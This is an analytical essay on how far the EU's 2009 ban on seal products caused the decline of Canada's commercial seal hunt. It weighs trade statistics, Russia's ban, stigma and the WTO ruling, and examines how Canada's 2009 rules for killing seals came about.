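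The final law left transit legal, so it matters whether skins stayed in the EU or only passed through. Sealing industry experts had feared that a ban would disrupt shipping routes, CTV News reported, but exporters could still fly Canadian skins to Russia via Frankfurt. In the earlier model, with both elasticities at 1, removing 5% of demand lowers the price by only 2.5%, compared with 16% for removing 30%. The European Commission judged that a sales ban would have a "medium" impact on Canada because so much of what Canada sent to the EU was re-exported. In the same document, it says the EU market receives about a third of world trade in seal products, but that figure alone overstates how much demand the ban could remove.

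### Where the exports went

Canada's exports of seal products peaked at about $18 million in 2006, then fell to $10 million in 2008 and $2.75 million in 2009. Pelts account for most of the drop between 2008 and 2009. The value of pelt exports fell by 97%, from $6.5 million to $181,000, while exports of seal oil fell by about a quarter. Over 80% of the oil went to Asian markets and about 5% to the EU.

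Norway, which is outside the EU, was the largest customer lost in 2009. It had bought $3.9 million of Canada's pelts in 2008, or 60% of the total, but bought less than $3,000 in 2009. Finland and Latvia, which had together bought 37% in 2008, also dropped out of the leading destinations. In 2010, when the EU's ban began to apply, Germany and Finland bought 99% of the pelts that Canada exported, though the total was only $813,000. Viewed alone, the 2010 figures would make the EU look like almost the entire market.

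Recorded sales outside the EU shrank almost to nothing, so they show no sign that exports were diverted there. By 2015, according to Lafrance, China was the largest foreign buyer of Canadian pelts, with 686. In 2016 Canada reported no exports of seal products.

That zero is somewhat suspect, because hunters landed 66,800 harp seals in the same year and somebody presumably bought them. The export series apparently omits skins that Canadian companies tanned before export, since its 2006 value for pelts, $16.4 million, matches the Commission's figure for raw skins alone. By 2010 processors were fully tanning about half of the pelts from Newfoundland and Labrador. The omission would also explain how sealers could earn $33.9 million from pelts in a year when recorded pelt exports came to half that. The series could therefore miss some diversion of tanned furs, and some of the fall in recorded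 exports may only reflect more tanning in Canada. Increased tanning is unlikely to explain much of the drop in 2009, when the catch and the price paid to hunters also collapsed.

Canadian companies imported 35,777 seal pelts in 2009, against 2,112 in 2007. Fisheries and Oceans Canada suggests that processors were looking for raw material because Canadian hunters had landed so little. But the industry supposedly had 60,000 unsold pelts in stock. Those pelts may have been the wrong grade, or some of the imports may have been Canadian skins coming back unsold. The trade statistics do not show whether either explanation is correct.

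### Choosing the years to compare

The ban's apparent effect in the official series depends heavily on which earlier years are used for comparison. Hunters took an average of 266,000 seals a year from 2006 to 2008 and 69,000 in the first three seasons after the ban applied, 2011 to 2013, a fall of 74%. But the average was already down to 73,000 in 2009 and 2010, the two seasons just before the ban applied, and the fall from that level is about 5%. Neither figure isolates the ban's effect, because the 74% includes the effects of everything else that happened to the fur trade in those years, and the 5% leaves out any effect the ban had before it applied.

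In a letter reported in The Canadian Press' *As Europe reviews its rules on seal products, Canada calls for easing* (2024), Canada's fisheries minister, Diane Lebouthillier, blamed EU regulations for a fall in seal product exports from $18 million in 2006 to $515,000 in 2022. About 87% of that fall had happened by the end of 2009, before any commercial sealer had lost a sale to the EU-wide ban itself.

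Pelt prices and the catch both fell between 2006 and 2009, as they would if buyers were disappearing. Between 2013 and 2015 the value per pelt rose from $28 to $31 while the catch fell from 98,000 to 35,000, which looks more like a shortage of supply, perhaps because crews had left sealing for good. But the statistics do not show which buyers left or why. Prices and catches would fall in the same way if Russian coat makers ran short of money, Norwegian traders worried about European law, or shoppers came to dislike sealskin.

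The early timing limits how much of the initial fall the ban can have caused, but the ban could still have prevented a recovery. Hunters took an average of 52,000 seals a year from 1983 to 1995, then 312,000 in 2002, when the European ban on whitecoats was still in force. The catch might have recovered again in the 2010s if the European market had stayed open, or it might have stayed where it was, and Canadian catch figures cannot show which.

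## How much of the seal hunt's decline the EU ban caused

The Canadian seal hunt collapsed between 2006 and 2009 and has not recovered. The collapse and the failure to recover may have different causes. Unsold skins can keep crews from hunting for a season or two, but not for fifteen years. The EU ban began to apply in August 2010, so it could explain a weak market in 2015 much more easily than a fall in prices in 2007.

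### The collapse of 2006 to 2009

The average value of a pelt more than doubled in the two years to 2006, and coat makers can switch to other furs. If the high price drove buyers away, the price should have fallen first, unsold skins should then have piled up, and the catch should have dropped only after crews noticed. Events followed that order. The price fell by about two-thirds in two years while hunters kept landing skins, and the industry began the 2009 season with about 60,000 unsold pelts, more than a quarter of what hunters had landed in 2008. But 60,000 pelts is less than one season's landings at the 2010 level, so buyers could have used them up in a year or so. If the high price had been the only problem, the market should then have recovered.

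The financial crisis of late 2008 may explain the last part of the collapse. Norway, which passed most of its Canadian skins on to Russia, all but stopped buying in 2009, when the Russian economy shrank sharply. But the price had already fallen in the springs of 2007 and 2008. A recession should also reduce demand for all furs, and only temporarily. In Nunavut, the mainly Inuit territory in Canada's Arctic, sales of other furs later exceeded $1 million a year for two years running, the highest on record, according to Radio Canada International's *Mysterious drop in Nunavut, Canada seal harvest*. Devin Imrie, the territory's acting director of fisheries and sealing, described demand for fox, wolf, wolverine and polar bear as exceptionally high. Sealskin did not share in that boom, so something specific to seals was probably holding it back, perhaps the EU's law, another country's law or the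 product's reputation.

The Belgian and Dutch bans of 2007 can hardly have removed much demand directly, since all the raw Canadian sealskins recorded in the EU's import statistics for 2006 went to Denmark. The Dutch law also came after the 2007 hunt, when the value per pelt had already dropped by almost half. The bans could still have reduced demand indirectly, because furriers who saw one country after another move against sealskin had a reason not to stock up on it.

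Some evidence suggests that the trade reacted before the EU-wide ban applied. In August 2009, David Barry of the Seal and Sealing Network, an industry lobby group, described omega-3 shipments to the EU as already lost (Taipei Times, 2009). But the EU had taken only about 5% of Canada's seal oil, and the big loss that year was in pelts.

Pelt sales through Finland and Latvia collapsed in 2009, which is consistent with traders fearing the vote, but the 2010 trade suggests that fear of the EU ban was not the main cause. If it had been, sales to Norway, whose own market the law did not close, should have held up better than sales to Germany and Finland. Instead, in 2010, after the law was adopted, Germany and Finland bought nearly all the pelts Canada exported, and Norway bought next to none. The total was small, however, and some of the purchases may have been made to stock up before August.

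If poor ice alone had caused the decline, the price of pelts should have risen, because hunters can reach fewer seals when ice forms late or breaks up early. But in 2009 the catch and the price fell together, and in 2011 the catch nearly halved while the value per pelt fell from $19 to $17. Ice may have made a bad season worse in either year, but demand must have been weak too. Poor ice is a better explanation for the fall in the catch from 2013 to 2015, when the price rose slightly, though crews leaving the hunt would have had the same effect.

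### Russia's market and Russia's ban

Judging by official figures, Russia probably took well over half of Canada's exported pelts, far more than the EU. Its exact share is unclear because the fisheries department's figure of 90% is an upper limit, Norwegian companies may have kept some skins, and others reached Russia through Germany or Finland.

According to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's management plan, the import ban by Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which shared a customs union, began in 2011. The exact start is unclear because in February 2012 Canada's trade minister told Parliament that the three countries had "proposed" sanctions on seal products, according to openparliament.ca, which republishes parliamentary debates. He may have been speaking loosely, or the ban may have taken effect in stages.

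The EU ban came too late to explain the collapse of the seal hunt, because shipments through Norway had already stopped in 2009. After the ban, the catch rose from 38,000 seals in 2011 to 98,000 in 2013, and the value per pelt rose from $17 to $28. These increases would be odd if Canada had just lost its main customer, but not if it had lost that customer in 2009.

The Russian ban is more likely to have prevented a recovery. Once Russian buyers had money again, they could no longer legally import the skins. In the supply and demand model used earlier, with both elasticities at 1, closing a market with 60% of world demand cuts the catch by 37%, compared with 16% for a market with 30%. If Russian demand would otherwise have returned, the Russian ban probably harmed the hunt more than the direct loss of European customers did.

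If the EU's law persuaded Russia to follow, some of that harm would count as an effect of the EU ban. The order of events is consistent with this, but the Russian government also had objections of its own. In March 2009, two months before the European Parliament voted, it banned the hunting of young harp seals in Russia. The same campaigns may have influenced both the European Parliament and the Russian government. Without testimony from the officials who drafted Russia's later ban, the sequence does not show that the EU ban led to it.

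The EU's influence is more plausible in Taiwan. Global Affairs Canada (2023), Canada's foreign and trade ministry, told a Senate committee that Taiwan admits seal oil only with certification that Indigenous people harvested it. Taiwan may have copied this rule from the EU's similar Inuit exception, or it may have arrived at the same compromise independently. The United States has restricted imports of seal products since 1972 under its Marine Mammal Protection Act. Its market was already closed during the 2006 boom, so the US restrictions cannot explain the later decline.

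### Why the hunt stayed small

Canada's remaining customers for seal products are mostly in Asia. *Sealing the Future*, a May 2024 report by the Standing Senate Committee on Fisheries and Oceans, lists Japan, Hong Kong and Vietnam as the largest export markets. Hong Kong and Norway buy seal oil in bulk, and Hong Kong and South Korea buy small amounts of frozen meat. These buyers have not replaced the old trade in skins, since total exports in 2022 were worth only about half a million dollars.

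The same Senate committee thought that demand for seal products exceeded supply. Alexis Deschênes, a member of Parliament from Quebec, made a similar claim about his province before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Fisheries and Oceans (2026). If they are right, foreign bans are not limiting the hunt today. But the senators' main example was a trade show where exhibitors sold more than $165,000 worth of finished seal products, not raw skins, in 2023. That is about half a percent of what sealers earned in 2006. The senators also heard that sealing is no longer profitable for most fishers. Buyers may well want more skins than hunters bring in, but not at a price that would persuade many crews to resume sealing.

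Crews that leave may not return when the price recovers. Frank Pinhorn of the Canadian Sealers Association told the Taipei Times that sealing provided between 15% and 50% of the income of an average fishing family in Newfoundland and Labrador. He had an interest in giving a high figure, but losing even 15% of its income would give a family reason to look for other work. The Senate committee adds that small harvests have interrupted the passing on of skills. A temporary loss of customers can therefore shrink the hunt permanently, whether they left because of the EU ban, the recession or the price.

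The ban's effect is harder to measure if hunters who quit do not readily come back. If Russian demand had collapsed but the European market had stayed open, a few more crews might have kept going through the worst years and expanded later. The supply and demand model leaves out this possibility because it treats leaving and returning as equally easy.

### What other hunts can tell us

No commercial hunt similar to Canada's could still sell to Europe after the ban, so there is no good comparison for measuring the ban's effect. The EU also shut out Norway's hunt and Namibia's hunt of Cape fur seals. If all three shrank, the cause could be the ban or a worldwide loss of interest in sealskin.

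Hunts inside the EU are also not much help in estimating the ban's effect. FACE, a European hunters' federation, complains in its *Fitness Check on the EU Seal Trade Regulation* that several member states allow people to shoot seals but not to sell them. Such hunting can continue without a market because its purpose is to protect fisheries, whereas the Canadian crews hunted for money.

Inuit hunts are the closest thing to a comparison group because the EU ban exempts them. Before the ban, Nunavut sent about 8,000 sealskins a year to auction, mostly from ringed seals, which Inuit prefer to eat. Afterwards the number fell to about 3,000, according to Radio Canada International, and Imrie said the ban had cut the world price of a pelt from about $60 to $30. The 63% fall in skins at auction suggests that the exempt hunt shrank almost as much as the non-exempt harp seal hunt, whose catch fell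 74% between 2006–2008 and 2011–2013.

But for years Inuit hunters could not use the exemption, because no Canadian body was recognised to certify their products. The Standing Senate Committee on Fisheries and Oceans notes that Canada and the EU agreed in 2014 on a way for Canadian Indigenous communities to benefit. The announcement came that October, more than four years after the restriction on sales began. Until then, hunters in Nunavut were in practice as shut out of the EU market as fishermen in Newfoundland. The similar declines before 2015 are therefore weak evidence on whether an exemption protects a hunt.

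The auction figures have other problems. The Nunavut government, which buys skins from hunters, kept paying its old rates of $25 to $60 after the world price fell, yet hunters brought in less than half as many skins. Imrie pointed out that inflation had eroded those rates, but that can hardly explain so large a fall. He did not know whether seals had become scarcer, hunters were making less effort or fewer people were hunting. Hunters reported seeing fewer ringed seals, but there was no count.

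The government also sold 2,000 tanned skins back to residents of the territory in one year, and sewers wanted more. If those 2,000 were in addition to the 3,000 sold at auction, the territory's sales fell by 38% rather than 63%.

Imrie's claim about the price is also hard to reconcile with the EU's share of the trade. In the model, halving the price requires losing 75% of world demand if the elasticities of supply and of demand elsewhere are both 1, and 50% if they are both 0.5. The highest estimate of the EU's share is about a third. So either other causes, such as the Russian ban, helped lower the price, or the EU's law also drove away buyers in countries where sealskin remained legal.

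### Stigma

There is good testimony that sealskin has a bad reputation, but weaker evidence that the law caused it. The certifying authorities in Nunavut and the Northwest Territories believe that Europeans see the law as a total ban and know little about the exception, according to a European Commission report quoted by Global Affairs Canada. They also complain that the system relies on paper certificates rather than newer technology such as QR codes. Shops that don't know about the exception will not order sealskin, and others may decide that the paperwork and awkward questions from customers aren't worth the trouble.

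Canadian shopkeepers may overstate what the law forbids. Darren Halloran, owner of the store Always in Vogue, told the Standing Senate Committee on Fisheries and Oceans that visitors from countries with bans want to buy sealskin and that retailers have to explain why they cannot. He may be right about Americans, but the EU lets travellers bring in seal products for personal use, so a German tourist could legally have taken sealskin home.

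If Europeans still wanted sealskin, Greenland should have benefited most, because its hunters could use the exception from the start. Yet reported trade under the exception averaged less than €300,000 a year from 2019 to 2022, so Europeans evidently did not replace Canadian sealskin with large amounts of Greenlandic sealskin. Stigma may have put buyers off, or there may have been little European demand in the first place. Low demand could explain a good deal, since so much of Canada's trade with the EU was only in transit.

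Shoppers may also care less than legislators about the law's moral distinction between Indigenous and commercial hunting. *Designed to Fail*, a journal article on the Inuit exception, points out that the law treats Indigenous hunting as morally acceptable and commercial hunting as not, although both kill seals. Someone who dislikes the killing of seals is unlikely to check the label for a certificate that the product came from an Indigenous hunt.

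The stigma is much older than the 2009 EU ban, though. Gil Theriault of the Intra-Quebec Sealers Association told the senators about thirty years of bullying and foreign interference, and Zoya Martin of the Nunavut government blamed the stigma on an anti-fur campaign that she considers ingrained in society. The ban gave the stigma official backing and may have made it worse, but the same campaigns also led to the ban.

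Inuit testimony has a similar problem with dates. Steven Lonsdale of the Qikiqtani Inuit Association told the committee that international bans had been "devastating" and that poverty and suicide rose dramatically afterwards. The communities he described had relied on sealskin income in the late 1970s and early 1980s, so much of the harm probably followed Europe's 1983 measure against whitecoats. The House of Commons Standing Committee on International Trade did find that the EU's measures have had a disproportionately negative impact on Indigenous peoples in Canada. Both may be right, but the 2009 law cannot have caused the older losses.

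### Public support for sealing

Subsidies can hide a ban's effect by keeping hunters at work when market prices alone would not. The clearest case is Nunavut, whose government paid hunters up to $60 for a skin when the world price was about $30 and covered the shipping when residents ordered tanned skins. Without these payments, the harvest would presumably have fallen further. The territory also aimed to sell at least a third of its skins elsewhere to preserve an outside market.

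The support that Global Affairs Canada describes goes to exporters. A general export programme gives small and medium-sized companies up to $50,000 each to enter new foreign markets. Between 2018 and late 2023, the government's trade advisers also provided seal exporters with 104 services, such as help with market access, at the request of 14 clients and five partner organisations. Assistance on this scale can help a small business find customers abroad, but it is unlikely to have affected the price of a raw pelt in Newfoundland. The Senate committee called for more support and urged the government to make sure that sealing is profitable for sealers.

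### The WTO ruling

The WTO upheld the moral basis of the ban, but that does not prove the ban worked. According to the WTO's *EC* (2021), a summary of the dispute, a panel of judges in November 2013 and the Appellate Body, which hears appeals, in May 2014 both found the ban "necessary to protect public morals", the wording of an exception in world trade law. Both objected to the ban's discriminatory exceptions, which the EU changed in 2015.

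To decide whether a measure is "necessary", WTO judges weigh how important its aim is, how much it contributes to that aim and how far it restricts trade, then ask whether a milder measure would do as well. A finding of necessity therefore implies that the ban made some contribution to its aim, which was to address Europeans' moral concerns about seal welfare. The ban could contribute to that by keeping seal products out of European shops, even if every skin went to Russia instead.

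Canada also argued that the ban broke a separate agreement on technical rules for products, which has its own test of whether a measure restricts trade more than necessary. The Appellate Body held that the panel's grounds for applying that agreement were wrong, and declared the panel's conclusions under it to have no legal effect. The judges did not have to estimate how many seals hunters would have killed without the ban, and neither set of findings includes such an estimate.

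### What each side says

Both sides in the dispute have reason to credit the ban with a large effect. Campaigners can claim a victory for the animals and for their donors. Sealers can claim that they would prosper if Europe reopened its market, and Canadian ministers can blame the EU for a decline that began before the ban took effect. Their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between opponents usually is, because their interests coincide on this point.

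The Brussels Times' *EU evaluation of import ban on seal products threatens protection* states that the law has spared "millions of seals". Comparing Canada's harp seal catch with its earlier average can produce a figure of that size. Canadian hunters took about 684,000 harp seals from 2011 to 2024. At the 2006–2008 average of 266,000 a year, they would have taken about 3.7 million, or three million more. The ban saved all of those seals only if it caused the entire decline. With the 2009–2010 average as the baseline, the difference is about 340,000.

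The International Fund for Animal Welfare (IFAW) makes a narrower claim. Barbara Slee, writing for the organisation, argues that the law has achieved its aims of harmonising the rules and keeping the products of commercial hunts out of EU shops. She thinks it makes no sense to judge the law by its effect on seal populations, because it was never meant to manage them. This is a fair reading of the law's main purpose, and it means her argument does not depend on any effect in Canada. *Canada-EU summit*, an article in The Conversation by a critic of the ban, says that IFAW also celebrates having instigated it.

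In *Europe must repeal its unjust seal products ban*, Manning, Busson and Duncan say that the Canadian Senate report clearly answers the European Commission's questions about the EU ban's effects. Manning and Busson were chair and deputy chair of the committee that wrote the report. The report says that bans by the EU, the United States and others continue to weaken the industry, but it relies mostly on witness testimony and does not separate the effect of the EU ban from that of the others. It also repeats the fisheries department's observation that the value of landings has been falling since 2006.

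In 2024, the federal fisheries minister and five other ministers signed a letter blaming the EU for the fall in exports, according to Cornwall Seaway News' *As Europe reviews its rules on seal products*. A statement to Parliament on openparliament.ca calls the EU once Canada's largest market for seal products, with sales of $5.4 million in 2006 and almost none since the ban. That would be 30% of Canada's seal exports in 2006, but Norway, which is outside the EU, bought about twice as much. The $5.4 million is also close to the $5.3 million of raw skins, mostly in transit, that the European Commission counted that year. If these are the same shipments, the $5.4 million includes skins that were only passing through the EU on their way to Russia.

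### The EU's own review

The European Commission could settle some of this with better data. It began a fitness check of the seal rules in May 2024 and accepted submissions until 7 August. Undercurrent News' *Canadians optimistic as EU begins review of its seal products ban* (2024) reported that the Commission planned to send a report to the European Parliament in 2025, but it did not do so that year. In October 2025, *Ban on the trade in seal products*, a written question from Henriksson (2025), a Finnish member of the European Parliament, still referred to the review as under way. In October 2026, Seals, Stigma and Survival still described the final report as delayed.

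The public consultation provides little evidence of what caused the decline. It drew 3,598 replies from the EU and its closest trading partners, according to a summary on the website of the Dutch animal-rights party Partij voor de Dieren. Two-thirds came from the Netherlands, partly because organisations and parties there had campaigned for people to respond. Canada sent 53. Only four respondents answered for an Inuit or other Indigenous community, and two for organisations that process or trade seal products. In *Acknowledging and Addressing the Absence of Greenlandic Input*, Burke and Kielsen (2025) found no sign in the published statistics of any contribution from Greenland, the only place whose hunters could use the exception from the beginning. The replies may show how strongly Dutch voters feel about seals, but they include almost nobody who could explain why buyers stopped ordering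 skins.

### A range for the ban's share

The EU ban's effect is hard to isolate statistically because there is only one hunt a year, and the recession, the EU ban and the Russian ban all came within about three years. The remaining option is to estimate the effect's size under different assumptions and judge which are plausible.

The average catch fell from 266,000 seals a year in 2006–2008 to 69,000 in 2011–2013, a drop of about 197,000. The model gives the percentage by which a loss of demand reduces the catch, which can be used to calculate what hunters would have caught without the ban. For example, if the ban removed 30% of demand and cut the catch by 16%, hunters would otherwise have taken about 82,000 seals a year. The ban would then account for about 14,000 of the 197,000 drop. In the table, the lower figure in each range assumes a price elasticity of 1 for both hunters and buyers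 elsewhere. The higher figure assumes that hunters respond more strongly to the price (2) and buyers elsewhere more weakly (0.5).

| Assumed effect on demand | Fewer seals killed per year because of the ban | Share of the decline |
|---|---|---|
| EU demand lost: 5% of the world total | 2,000–3,000 | 1–1.5% |
| EU demand lost: 30% | 14,000–23,000 | 7–12% |
| EU demand lost: 30%, and demand elsewhere down by a fifth | 23,000–41,000 | 12–21% |
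| EU demand lost: 30%, and demand elsewhere down by half | 48,000–91,000 | 24–46% |

The first row is probably too low, because it leaves out coats sewn outside the EU for Europeans and any stigma that spread to other countries. The second row overstates the direct loss by including skins that only passed through the EU, but this may roughly offset what the first row omits. The last row is right only if the EU's law drove away half the buyers in the rest of the world. The biggest loss of buyers outside the EU, on the Norwegian route to Russia, happened in 2009, when a recession and a glut of unsold pelts could also explain it.

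The ban therefore probably caused about 5% to 25% of the decline, and my best guess is around 10%. The evidence for this estimate is thin. The share could be higher if the EU ban helped persuade Russia to adopt its own, or if it pushed out crews who would otherwise have stayed in sealing and expanded later. It could also be close to zero if European shoppers had already lost interest in seal products. If the same share held through 2024, the ban spared roughly 150,000 to 760,000 harp seals over 14 seasons.

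## Whether the way seals were killed changed

After Europe closed its market to newborn seals in 1983, Canadian hunters stopped killing them commercially and took slightly older ones instead. European pressure explains much of that change. In 2009 Canada changed the steps a hunter must follow with every seal. European pressure probably explains only part of this later change, and it is hard to tell how much it reduced suffering.

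### The end of the whitecoat hunt

The 1983 directive barred commercial imports of skins from harp seal pups (whitecoats) and hooded seal pups (bluebacks). Its official grounds were conservation, not cruelty. According to the European Commission, studies had raised doubts about the state of both species' populations and the effect of hunting on them. The directive exempted Inuit products because traditional Inuit hunting left the pups alone.

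Sealers could avoid this ban by waiting until harp seals lost their white coats, at about two weeks old, because Europe still admitted skins taken after that. The directive therefore gave hunters an incentive to kill older seals, but not to change how they killed them.

The catch fell by more than half, but Canada did not ban the commercial whitecoat hunt until 1987. A Royal Commission led by the judge Albert Malouf had reviewed the industry and concluded in 1986 that clubbing, done properly, was no crueller than the methods of commercial slaughterhouses. It still recommended ending the whitecoat hunt because the public found it unacceptable.

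Canada also had to consider its fish exports, which were worth far more than sealskins. According to *Canada's Commercial Seal Hunt* (2016), an IFAW booklet that argues for ending the hunt, the government faced the threat of a British boycott of Canadian fish. By 1987 sealers had already lost the main market for whitecoat skins, so the prohibition cost them little and may have protected the fish trade.

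The directive and the Canadian law that followed it spared nursing pups even after the hunt grew again, but in a typical year most of the seals killed were only a few weeks older. In 1995 the fisheries minister, Brian Tobin, raised the quota by 30% and introduced subsidies. IFAW counts almost 3.5 million seals killed from 1996 to 2008, or about 270,000 a year, and says that more than 98% of the animals killed are between three weeks and three months old.

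The switch to beaters may even have made clean kills harder. Whitecoats stay on the ice, but beaters can swim, and hunters often shoot them from boats. According to the European Commission's 2008 assessment, shooting from an unstable platform or in a snowstorm probably lowers the rate of clean shots.

### Strike, check and bleed

Canada's current procedure has three steps. The hunter first shoots the seal or strikes its head with a club or hakapik, then checks that the skull has broken, and then bleeds the animal before skinning it. The last two steps are included because a seal that has been shot or struck may still be conscious, or may regain consciousness while being skinned.

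Until 11 February 2009, Canada's *Marine Mammal Regulations* (2008) described a blinking reflex test, in which the hunter touched the seal's eye and looked for a glassy stare and no blink. Since 12 February 2009, the amended regulations have required hunters to feel the skull instead. They define the skull as crushed only if both halves have broken so that neither feels solid.

Canada had published a draft of the changes on 27 December 2008. Environment News Service's *Canada 'Tweaks' Seal Hunt Rules to Avert EU Trade Ban* (2008) gives unreliability as the stated reason for dropping the blink test. The draft also required 60 seconds of bleeding before skinning, and barred hunters from clubbing a seal older than a year unless they had shot it first. This last rule changed almost nothing, because fewer than 1% of the seals killed were that old.

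A larger gap was that hunters could still shoot seals in the water, where they could not carry out the new checks. A wounded seal may sink or swim away before anyone reaches it, and the rules on skinning do not protect seals lost this way.

### Veterinary advice or European pressure

Canada had begun work on its new regulations before the Commission's proposal of 23 July 2008, which would have admitted seal products from countries with effective humane-killing laws. The regulations look like a response to the proposal only because they came less than seven months after it.

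In comments to the government on a proposed bleeding rule, dated 4 January 2008, IFAW said it had recommended immediate bleeding since at least 1998 and that independent experts had done the same in 2001 (IFAW 2008). The government's draft cited a 2005 report by the Independent Veterinarians Working Group. Fisheries and Oceans Canada made the three steps a condition of sealing licences for the 2008 hunt and expected to write them into the regulations for 2009, according to its *Seal Management Measures*. Phil Jenkins, the department's spokesman, gave the same timetable to FiskerForum, a fishing news site, in 2008. The version he described still used the blink test, followed by a cut through the main arteries under the flippers.

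The rules therefore can't have originated with the July proposal, but they could still have been a response to earlier European pressure. By the time Canada consulted on bleeding, the European Parliament had asked for a ban, Belgium and the Netherlands had passed their own, and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) had published its opinion. Canada had also had the 2001 advice for seven years and the 2005 report for more than two. The delay may reflect how slow regulation often is, or officials may have acted only when they saw a market at risk.

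In its own impact analysis, quoted by Environment News Service, the department conceded that the rules would raise sealers' costs by "reducing the speed of the harvest", but said they would help Canada keep its international reputation for a "humane hunt". A government worried about its reputation abroad in late 2008 was surely thinking partly of Europe. Jenkins credited the veterinarians. The two explanations are compatible, since the veterinarians' advice could have supplied the content of the rules and the threatened ban could have given the government a reason to act on that advice.

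Comparing the Canadian rules with the Commission's criteria helps a little.

| Commission's criterion, July 2008 | Canadian rules |
|---|---|
| Specify weapons for pups and for adults | No clubbing of seals over a year old unless the hunter has shot them first |
| Check that the seal is irreversibly unconscious before bleeding it or going on to the next | Check the skull, though not always before shooting another seal |
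| Bleed each seal before stunning another | Bleed each seal for 60 seconds before skinning |
| Train hunters | Training compulsory for commercial sealers |
| Let outsiders observe with few obstacles | Unlicensed observers must keep their distance |

The similarities between the Canadian and EU rules are limited evidence that the EU influenced Canada. EFSA had recommended stunning, checking and bleeding in 2007, and the Commission based its criteria on that opinion, so Canada and the EU could have arrived at similar rules by following similar veterinary advice. The differences are more informative. Canada dropped the blink test, but the Commission would have accepted either a blink test or a skull check, so Canada didn't need to make that change to meet the Commission's criteria.

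Canada also left out something the Commission had asked for. In a second comment that December, IFAW (2008) wanted hunters to check each seal immediately, before hooking it or stunning another. In a later booklet, the group complained that the rules do not always require this. If Canada had been determined to qualify for the European exemption, it would presumably have required the check every time. Veterinary advice probably determined most of the rules' content, though Europe may have led Canada to adopt them a year or two sooner.

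### How the humane-killing option disappeared

Canada would have needed to do more to qualify. The consultancy COWI, which compared sealing countries for the Commission, judged Norway's management system the most developed. It put Canada in a second group, with Finland, Greenland, Namibia and Sweden, where the legal framework was fairly good but enforcement and training requirements had marked weaknesses. A conditional ban might have had the most effect on enforcement and training requirements.

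Some members of the European Parliament tried to refine the option. Christel Schaldemose proposed that the Commission take care not to undermine existing welfare gains, and she wanted rules on ammunition as well as weapons, according to *8 Amendments of Christel Schaldemose* on Parltrack, an online record of EU lawmaking. Parltrack's record of amendments by Jan Cremers, another member, shows that he proposed tying exceptions to welfare conditions that the authorities could effectively enforce.

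Parliament and the Council dropped the option anyway. According to Parltrack, the Danish, Romanian and Austrian delegations abstained when the Council adopted the final text. By then, Canada's new rules had been in force for one season.

### How many seals died badly

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that some hunters skinned seals that were still conscious, but it could not say how many. The European Commission's internal review board then asked for an estimate of the share of seals killed unacceptably. The Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2008) could not give one, but it concluded that the main commercial hunts would not meet best practice. Reports by campaigners and industry groups also described serious failings, though EFSA warned that both could be biased.

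Veterinarians who studied the Canadian hunt in 2001 reached very different conclusions about how humanely seals were killed. A team invited by IFAW examined 76 skulls and judged that 42% had too little damage to guarantee that the seal was unconscious when skinned. Pierre-Yves Daoust and colleagues observed hunters and concluded in the *Canadian Veterinary Journal* in 2002 that at best 98% of the seals died in an acceptably humane way.

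The two figures measure different things. A skull shows where the blow landed and how much bone it broke, but not how long the animal stayed conscious. Observation can show that, but a hunter has strong reason to take care when a veterinarian is beside him. At the average catch of 2006 to 2008, a failure rate of 2% would mean about 5,000 bad deaths a year, and a rate of 42% about 112,000. Because the estimates from before the new rules vary so widely, even a large improvement afterwards would be hard to detect.

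The 2009 rules should have helped if sealers obeyed them, because checking the skull can reveal that a careless blow has only stunned a seal. IFAW says that video from later hunts shows hunters hooking live pups through the face and cutting open seals that were still breathing. The footage proves that bad kills continued, but it can't be used to estimate how common they were, because campaigners film where they can get close and publish the worst of what they find.

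The collapse of the market may also have affected how carefully crews worked, though it's unclear in which direction. With fewer boats racing for a shared quota, crews would have had more time for each animal. But the sealers who remained in 2010 killed about four times as many seals each as the year before, possibly because they were the most skilled or because they were more rushed.

There is also no clear sign that Europe influenced hunters' choice of weapon. EFSA reported in 2007, before the EU had proposed any law, that rifles already seemed to be replacing hakapiks and other methods. Rifles are not always more humane, since EFSA considered a well-aimed hakapik effective on young seals, and a badly aimed bullet can leave a seal wounded and out of reach. Canada still allows hunters to use clubs, hakapiks, rifles and shotguns, according to Lafrance.

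### Checking a kill on moving ice

The EU dropped the conditional design because it doubted that anyone could consistently verify how hunters killed seals. In April 2007, the European Commission had sent two veterinarians to Newfoundland for a week at the Canadian minister's invitation, but they never saw a seal killed. The Commission blamed Canada for failing to arrange access, but also the weather and the ice.

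Someone has to watch the killing, in person or on film, because inspectors at the dock can't tell from a skin whether the seal was conscious when the hunter removed it. The skull might show this, but IFAW says that sealers leave more than 90% of the meat on the ice or throw it in the sea, and they presumably discard many of the skulls with it. The December 2008 draft raised the possibility of cameras on helicopters, which could record whether a hunter paused to check and bleed a seal but could hardly show whether he had felt the skull properly.

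Canada has since made independent observation harder. The Canada Gazette (2015) records a law that increased the distance unlicensed observers must keep from sealers from half a nautical mile to one nautical mile (1,852 metres). Observers can apply for a licence to come closer, and the rule may well have protected crews from disruption. But the Commission had wanted outsiders to have easy access in 2008, and the rule did the opposite. Canada risked no EU trade by making this change, because the EU had already closed its market to commercial sealers regardless of how they killed seals.

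The verification argument is reasonable, but the EU applied it unevenly. In its own assessment, the Commission described indigenous hunting as dispersed, opportunistic and mostly done by one person at a time, which makes it even harder to inspect than a commercial fleet. It also noted that some subsistence hunters use nets, and EFSA considered it inherently inhumane to trap seals underwater in nets until they suffocate. Yet the EU set no welfare condition for products from Inuit hunts until 2015. There were good reasons for the exception, above all the livelihoods of Inuit communities, but those hunts did not offer better assurance of humane killing.

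### Russia's ban on hunting young seals

In March 2009, Russia banned the killing of harp seals under 12 months old. The natural resources minister, Yuri Trutnev, defended the ban on moral grounds and described the hunt as a slaughter of defenceless animals.

The Russian rule went much further than Canada's 1987 law, which protected harp seals only until they shed their white coats. More than 98% of the seals killed in Canada's commercial hunt are under three months old, so the same rule in Canada would have ended that hunt almost entirely.

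Russia banned the hunting of young seals while the Commission's conditional proposal was still before the European Parliament, but the ban does not look like an attempt to qualify under it. The proposal would have required better weapons, checks and training, and a country that stops hunting young seals has few skins left to certify. The ban is therefore better evidence that moral objections to seal hunting influenced Russia than that access to the European market did.

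### Fewer seals or better deaths

The main argument against an unconditional ban is that careful killing costs sealers money and the ban does not reward them for it. Canada's department admitted that the three steps slow hunters down, and a crew paid by the skin loses more income the longer it spends checking. The EU also treated Norway, which had the best management system in COWI's comparison, the same as countries with weaker systems.

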